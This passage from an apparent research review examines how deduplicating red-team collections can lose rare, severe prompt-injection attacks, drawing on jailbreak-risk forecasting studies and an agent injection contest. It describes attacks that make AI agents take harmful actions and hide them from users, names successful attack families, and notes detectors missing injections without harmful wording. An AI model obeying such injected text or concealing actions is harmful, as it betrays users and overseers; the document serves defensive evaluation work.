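This remedy does not help when contestants copy one another. If a forum post teaches 20 readers the crossword attack, they will appear to have discovered it independently. Chao's original work also assumed a closed population, which doesn't change during the study. But attackers invent new methods and abandon those that stop working, and the email contest's blocklist pushed them to do so.

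The assumptions fit best when a researcher samples many prompts from one language model with one fixed instruction, as Jones and colleagues did. Those samples are independent and the population does not change. But the estimate then applies to what that model would write next, and people may use attacks that it would almost never write.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of their test queries to forecast three quantities for a much larger number of queries:

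- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once.

If query *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the aggregate risk is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where Π means the product over all queries.

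Removing repeats can greatly lower the aggregate risk calculated from a collection without changing the worst-query risk. Suppose 1,000 readers send nearly identical pleas, each with a 0.1 percent chance of drawing out the ending. The aggregate risk is 63 percent. If a filter keeps only one plea, the calculated aggregate risk falls to 0.1 percent, while the worst-query risk stays at 0.1 percent.

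To forecast the worst-query risk, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it. Suppose the line gives a highest probability of 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast for the highest probability is about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries, 1.7 percent among 100,000 and 6.5 percent among a million.

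In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The line can vary considerably between evaluation sets because it is fitted to only ten scores.

The method relies on each query's rank, which a filter can change. Suppose a filter deletes 900 of 1,000 queries, all low-risk repeats, and keeps the ten riskiest. The riskiest of 1,000 queries is now the riskiest of 100, so the line overstates how common such queries are by a factor of ten. The forecast for 100,000 queries rises from 1.7 percent to 6.5 percent, which was the earlier forecast for a million. If the ten riskiest queries are near-duplicates of each other, the filter may keep only one of them. The line will then be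 based mostly on less risky queries, and the forecast could be too low.

Stored group sizes can restore the original ranks if the deleted queries were about as risky as the ones kept, but the paraphrase experiments showed that similarly worded queries can differ in risk.

### When a kind of prompt is missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can be too low even when this is true, because a small test set may contain no examples of a rare, risky kind of prompt. They divide the forecast's error into random noise, error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail, and error from missing kinds of prompt. Noise and curvature can raise or lower the forecast, but a missing kind can only lower it.

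One test used a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. The riskiest prompts, which a program had optimised to extract the password, made up 0.32 percent of the total. A test set of 44 prompts would contain 0.14 of them on average, and a deployment set of 891 would contain almost three. The test set therefore usually missed the kind of prompt that caused the worst failures in deployment.

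In a variation, the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. This is the closest available evidence on how filtering out whole families affects a forecast, although the researchers chose the families themselves rather than using a similarity filter.

They also got forecasts that were too low with real prompts. They used toxic messages from the WildChat records to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. Missing kinds of prompt may not fully explain this, since a curved tail can also make a forecast too low.

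Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting method may not help. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the latter. Their solution is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which requires examples of the rare prompts during training.

If a filter treats a rare kind of prompt as a duplicate and deletes it, every test set drawn from the filtered collection will lack it. Without the filter, one random test set might miss that kind of prompt, but the next might include it.

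### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues instead estimate the chance that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. When that chance is very small, ordinary sampling takes thousands of answers, so they add a vector to the model's activations to make it produce harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, add up the weights, and divide by the total number of answers.

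This corrects for oversampling harmful answers, just as group sizes correct for undersampling common prompts. The same condition applies, so the altered model must have some chance of giving every answer the original could give, which mixing the original model into it ensures. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from only 500 answers.

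This estimate covers a single wording, so deleting other prompts doesn't change it. A maker who keeps one plea out of 1,000 can measure its risk very precisely and still not know the risk of the other 999. Angell and colleagues also combine their estimates for many prompts to predict the risk of untested prompts, and that prediction does depend on which prompts are chosen.

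## How rare and severe attacks can be lost, kept and checked for

Similarity filters don't account for how severe, rare or difficult an attack is, where difficulty means how seldom it works or how strong a defence it has to beat. A filter may therefore treat a plea for the ending of a novel and an almost identical plea for another borrower's home address as duplicates, and keep either one.

### Severity, rarity and difficulty

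The three properties do come together when a developer estimates expected harm:

Expected harm = *n* × *p* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm of one success. Suppose readers send the library's chatbot 900 pleas for an ending, each with a 1 percent chance of success and a harm of 1. Their total expected harm is 9. A single request for a borrower's address, with a 50 percent chance of success and a harm of 100, adds 50. That request is about a thousandth of the attempts but accounts for about 85 percent of the expected harm. If the developer had rated its harm at 10, it would add only 5, less than the pleas, so the ranking depends on the developer's judgment of harm.

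A filter is no more likely to delete a severe prompt than a mild one with the same neighbours. But severe prompts may often have close neighbours, because people who find a method that works tend to reuse it for other goals. The group of similar prompts then includes both mild and severe requests, and the filter can keep a mild one and delete the severe ones.

An attack that is rare in a benchmark can be popular with attackers. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct prompt injections and sorted thousands of them by how they subvert a model. Contestants in the email-assistant contest favoured mechanisms that curated benchmarks undersample. Only about 2 percent of the distinct prompts from that contest and one other achieved their objective. If a group of 50 matching prompts contains one that worked, a filter that keeps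 one prompt at random will discard the successful one 98 percent of the time.

The meaning of "severity" also needs checking in any dataset that uses the word. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses it to mean a detector's confidence that the attacks it misses are safe. Three detectors scored between 0.99 and 1 on this measure, which is unrelated to how much harm the missed attacks would do.

### What a contest's hardest-won attacks were worth

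Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection contest gives the best public evidence of what a collection loses without its difficult attacks. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary task, such as checking email or fixing code. The contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read during the task, and used it to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

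The harms ranged from marking an email about a contract deadline as read to adding a backdoor to a program. Each scenario fixed the harm in advance, so the success rates measure how difficult the attacks were. An attack that beat a very robust model could still have a fairly mild effect.

The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest target, with a success rate of 8.5 percent over about 19,600 attempts, or roughly 1,670 successes. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest, with a success rate of 0.5 percent over about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 successes.

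The organisers removed exact repeats with a hash function called MD5, but they deleted a copy only if someone had sent the same text to the same model in the same scenario. This was a good choice because a text that works on nine models leaves nine records, whereas hashing the text alone would leave one and discard the other eight results.

They then built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks by sampling at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. The cap works like a quota. It kept 344 of Gemini's successes, about a fifth, and 44 of those against Opus, about three quarters. A proportional sample of the same size would have kept 31 percent of the successes against every model, which is only about 19 of the 60 against Opus. (These figures are approximate because the published success rates are rounded.)

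Those 44 attacks were unusually powerful. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the whole benchmark on every model, the 44 attacks succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of tries against each of the other models. The 276 attacks that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded in 0 percent of tries against Opus and 1 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 44 attacks, the lowest of their success rates has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Contestants may also have inflated the rates by adapting attacks from one model to another. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

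A developer who draws 100 attacks at random from this benchmark to save money will get one or two of the 44 on average, and will miss all of them 18.5 percent of the time. A sample that misses all 44 could still contain attacks that work on Opus. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it in the rerun, including at least half of the 44, which leaves at most about 45 working attacks from other models among the remaining 2,635.

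The cap can also lose rare attacks, because it takes no account of method. If one model had 100 successes in a scenario and only one used an unusual method, the cap would have a 9 percent chance of keeping that one. The contest shows that a small, hard-won part of a collection can be valuable, but it doesn't show how often a similarity filter would delete attacks like the 44, because the organisers did not apply one.

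### When a family survives and its reach is lost

Dziemian and colleagues did group the successful attacks by similarity, although they deleted nothing. They wanted to find attacks that work almost anywhere with only small changes. They computed embeddings, linked every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and formed groups from chains of links, as many duplicate filters do. Five groups covered at least three scenarios:

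| Attack family | Successes | Authors | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends to be a simulation | 63 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| Claims to be a new protocol | 11 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Presents a formatted list of rules | 18 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Assigns the agent a behaviour mode | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Starts with harmless content | 19 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

A filter with the same settings would keep one attack from each group. All five families would remain, so counting families alone would show no loss. But the filtered collection would contain only one simulation attack, with a success in one scenario against one model. An engineer reading the collection could not tell it apart from an attack that had worked once, and might fix the most urgent flaw last.

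Recording the size of each group would help only a little, since the group of six covers more scenarios than the group of 19. Size can also reflect one person's persistence, and the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Anyone who deletes matching prompts from a collection should at least store the number of authors, scenarios and models with the prompt they keep, which takes almost no space.

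Summaries can also lose rare methods. To list the strategies in the contest, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model give each submission up to eight strategy tags, for a total of more than 150,000. They grouped the tags into nearly 1,000 clusters using k-means. A model then named each cluster from ten of its tags, chosen at random. Another model shortened the list, and the researchers edited the result by hand into the final 27 strategies.

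An average cluster held about 150 tags. If five of them described an unusual method, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 70 percent of the time. Even a method with its own cluster could be dropped when the researchers reduced nearly 1,000 names to 27. They then labeled every attempt using the 27 strategies, so an attack that used a 28th would probably get the label of the strategy it most resembled. This labeling removes nothing from the data, but a maker who later used the 27 labels to decide what to keep would not know that the other method existed.

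Dziemian and colleagues left repeated strategies in the data. This makes their success rates for each strategy harder to interpret, but anyone with access to the data can still try a different rule for removing duplicates.

### What each remedy has going for it

Since no study appears to have measured the loss of severe attack families, no one has shown that any remedy prevents it. The closest tests are these:

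| Remedy | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Keep everything, with group labels | Used to separate training from test data |
| Give repeats less weight | Training language models on web pages |
| Keep the most severe prompt in each group | None found |
| Exempt severe prompts from deletion | None found |
| Review merges from a log | Reviews of sampled matches, without a count of rare attacks saved |
| Plant known attacks and count survivors | A similar test for filters that group malware |

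### Keeping everything, with group labels

The safest remedy is to delete nothing and record which prompts a filter would have merged. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took this approach to near-duplicates among malicious skills for AI agents. They first removed copies that were identical or differed only in formatting, which reduced the collection from 8,414 skills to 7,539. A looser similarity test then grouped these into 4,588 structural families. Keeping one skill per family would have deleted another 2,951, or 39 percent of the remaining skills. They kept all 7,539 and used the families only to study reuse and to stop related skills from appearing in both the training and test data.

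Their results suggest that deleting the related skills would have gained little. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best detector scored 0.932 with a random split and 0.916 when each malicious family was kept on one side of the split. The score fell to 0.665 when the test skills came from sources absent from the training data, so differences between sources explain much more of the detector's apparent success than related skills do.

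Group labels would protect rare attacks better if they followed method as well as wording. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an encoder to represent how an injection is built instead of what it requests, then clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with their own labels. Agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly better than without the instruction. The clusters are too unreliable to decide what to delete, but they could help find pairs of prompts that a wording filter would merge even though their methods differ. No source reports testing this. A prompt will often need several labels, because attacks usually combine techniques.

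Storing repeats is cheap, but keeping them creates larger problems. Each user of the collection has to decide how to handle them, so two teams may report different results from the same data. The maker also has to guard a larger store of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues share their full dataset only with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The public gets 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on no closed model. This is a responsible way to publish, but the public attacks transfer poorly to other models, so outside researchers cannot check whether a filter would lose the powerful ones.

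### Giving repeats less weight

A maker who trains a model on the collection can keep every prompt and draw the common ones less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, tested this on web pages. They first trained a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the three before it. The commonness of a text *x* with *N* tokens is the geometric mean of those predictions:

*p*(*x*) = (Π *P*(*w*ᵢ | the three tokens before it))^(1/*N*)

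A text full of familiar phrases gets a high value, whatever its length. The researchers sorted the texts by commonness, divided them into 20 equal groups, and gave each group a sampling weight proportional to (1/*p*)^*T*, without setting a threshold for whether two texts are duplicates. They chose *T* so that the most unusual group had ten times the weight of the most common.

They then trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on three versions of the pages. Average accuracy on 12 tests was 36.8 percent with the original pages, 37.4 percent with near-duplicates removed, and 38.6 percent with reweighting. Reweighting also helped on collections that others had already deduplicated. Computing the weights took seven hours on four processor cores, while training took at least 930 hours of graphics-processor time.

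The deduplicated version had also been cleaned in other ways, which weakens the comparison with deletion. Deletion did better on two of the 12 tests, both about factual knowledge. An average over reading and reasoning tests also provides very little evidence about rare attacks.

Suppose the library's collection has 1,000 pleas, the question about living characters and the crossword, and that the crossword gets a weight of 1 while the other prompts, which all use familiar phrases, get 0.1. In 10,000 draws, the crossword comes up about 99 times instead of 10. The question about living characters still comes up about 10 times, because it is worded like a plea and gets the same weight. Reweighting therefore doesn't make a rare variant come up more often if it is worded like common prompts, but it does keep the variant, whereas a filter might delete it.

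The method also gives more weight to noise. If the collection contains the 60 messages of random keystrokes from readers, each gets a weight of 1 because it looks extremely unusual. Their share of the training examples rises from about 6 to 37 percent. He et al. used web text that others had already cleaned, but a red-team collection may contain many failed experiments. A maker would have to remove the gibberish first and risk losing encoded attacks with it.

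Weights are less useful when people have to read the prompts or pay for each test. A team that can read or test only 500 prompts will probably leave out those with low weights. A team that wants to know how often attacks occur needs the opposite correction, inverse-probability weights that restore common prompts to their original share.

### Using severity to decide what stays

A filter can use severity by keeping the most severe prompt in each group of matches. If the library's filter groups 50 prompts asking how a book ends with one asking for a borrower's address, this rule keeps the address request. A filter can also exempt every prompt above a chosen level of severity from deletion. The exemption is safer when a group contains two severe prompts that work differently, because the first rule would keep only one of them.

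Both rules can still let an unusual method be merged with a common one, because severity labels protect serious goals rather than methods. The question about living characters and a plain plea both give away the ending of a novel, so they are equally severe, and neither rule makes the filter keep the question. A maker who wants to protect both serious goals and unusual methods needs a label for each, much as FairDeDup needs a list of the groups it should represent.

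Exemptions also bring back the repetition the filter was meant to remove. If someone has sent 500 rewordings of the request for an address, all 500 stay and dominate any average score. The maker could exempt only the first 20 in each group, or keep them all and give each one less weight in scoring.

The larger difficulty is that people disagree about severity. When Timm and colleagues prepared requests about weapons and cyberattacks, two experts rated each technical request for feasibility and potential harm. They mostly agreed, but their ratings were more mixed for chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have an ordinary industrial use. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that one source had labelled malicious and another harmless. They left all 34 out of their main tests and kept them separately rather than guess which label was right.

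Labels for whether an attack succeeded are also uncertain, and a collection's maker may need them to decide whether a severe-looking prompt is a real threat. Timm and colleagues compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge missed 23.6 percent of the true successes overall and a third of those in biology. It wrongly labeled 2.3 percent of the failures as successes.

The human labels also had errors. Reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which people and the judge had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned the original human label in 18 cases. The original labellers had found five successful attacks on GPT-5.5, one of the most robust models in the test, but the reviewers rejected all five. Labelling errors are a particular problem for rare attacks, because one wrong label can create or erase the only known success.

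Repeats offer some protection against such mistakes. If the judge misses 23.6 percent of successes, an attack family with one successful prompt has a 23.6 percent chance of getting no exemption. With three successful prompts and independent errors, that chance falls to 1.3 percent. Errors on similar prompts are probably not independent, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a maker should label prompts before removing duplicates, while there are several chances to recognise each attack.

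A detector's score is a poor substitute for a severity label. Biswas tested three detectors on instructions hidden inside documents and found that they responded mainly to harmful wording. All three classified attacks that redirected a model without such wording as safe, with high confidence. If the makers of a collection exempted only high-scoring prompts from deduplication, many of these attacks could still be removed.

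### Reviewing merges from a log

The maker of a collection can undo a bad merge by keeping a log and the deleted text. Each log entry should contain both prompts, their similarity, the rule that matched them, and what is known about their authors, goals and results. Yang and colleagues kept such a log and had experts audit samples from the automated stages. No source seems to have measured how many rare attacks such a review would save.

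A small review can miss errors that matter across a large collection. Wang and colleagues had reviewers judge 72 pairs of skills drawn from within structural families, without seeing how the program had grouped them. Even if a review of that size finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 4 percent. If that rate applied to the 2,951 skills that a one-per-family rule would delete, about 120 deletions would be wrong.

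A person who spent 20 seconds on each deletion would need 556 hours to review 100,000 of them. A reviewer can save time by starting with merges in which the deleted prompt worked on a model where the kept one failed, or had a more serious goal. The overall success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest was 3.2 percent. If the deleted prompts had succeeded at that rate, checking only the successful ones would take about 18 hours. This would miss attacks that failed during collection but would work on a different model, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the failures.

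### Planting known attacks

None of these remedies measures how many rare attacks a filter deletes. A collection's maker can measure this by adding known rare attacks before filtering and counting how many remain. No source has done this for rare attacks in a red-team collection.

*APT-ClaritySet* (2025) describes a similar test for malware, with 1,181 programs in 221 groups, made by altering malware in ways that don't change what it does. The researchers ran the variants in an isolated environment to confirm that they behaved alike, and two experts agreed on 96.8 percent of the group labels. A filter should keep the 85 programs that are alone in their groups and merge the variants within each of the other groups.

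That design mainly tests whether a filter can find duplicates that look different. A test for lost attacks also needs prompts that look alike and work differently. It could run as follows:

1. Write attacks from families that the collection lacks. Make some unlike anything in it, and give others nearly the same wording as a common attack.
2. Vary the size of the families, with some of one prompt, some of three and some of ten.
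3. Insert the prompts at random positions, without any visible mark, before the first filtering step.
4. Run the whole process several times, because the order of the file and the random starting points can change which prompts survive.
5. Count the families that remain, separately for isolated and close variants.

The result should be compared with random deletion at the same rate. Golchin and Wetter's filter removed 60 percent of AdvBench. Deleting 60 percent at random would keep 40 percent of single planted prompts, and at least one member of 78 percent of families of three and more than 99 percent of families of ten. A filter that kept 90 percent of isolated single prompts would do much better than chance. If it kept only 20 percent of close variants, it would do worse than chance on those, and a single combined figure could hide that.

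The test also needs a fair number of planted prompts. If 30 single prompts all survive, the true rate of loss could still be almost 10 percent. Being 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent requires at least 59 prompts, all of which survive.

If people will read the collection, keeping an attack in it is not enough, because they may never notice it among 100,000 prompts. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) uses a measure that would help. It studies bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run, and plots the number of distinct bugs found against the number of test programs examined, averaged over 100 runs. One method found 24 bugs in the first 64 programs, then went through long stretches without finding another, mainly because it had misclassified some of the programs. A red-team version would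 count how many planted families a reader had found after 50, 100 or 500 prompts.

Writing good plants takes the most work. Someone must show that each close variant works differently from the common attack, ideally by finding a model that resists one but not the other. The plants can also be too easy. A maker who knows what they are may adjust the threshold until the filter keeps them, so a second set should stay hidden until the end. A test made from known methods may also be a poor guide to how the filter treats methods nobody has thought of.

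The planted prompts can be harmless, because a similarity filter doesn't use severity. A harmless goal can replace a harmful one as long as this barely changes how similar the prompt is to its neighbours. A rule that does use severity would need a severity label assigned to each planted prompt.

Finally, the maker should filter the real collection again without the planted prompts. During the test, the filter may have kept a planted prompt and deleted the genuine ones that matched it. Removing the planted prompts from that output would then leave no example of that attack.
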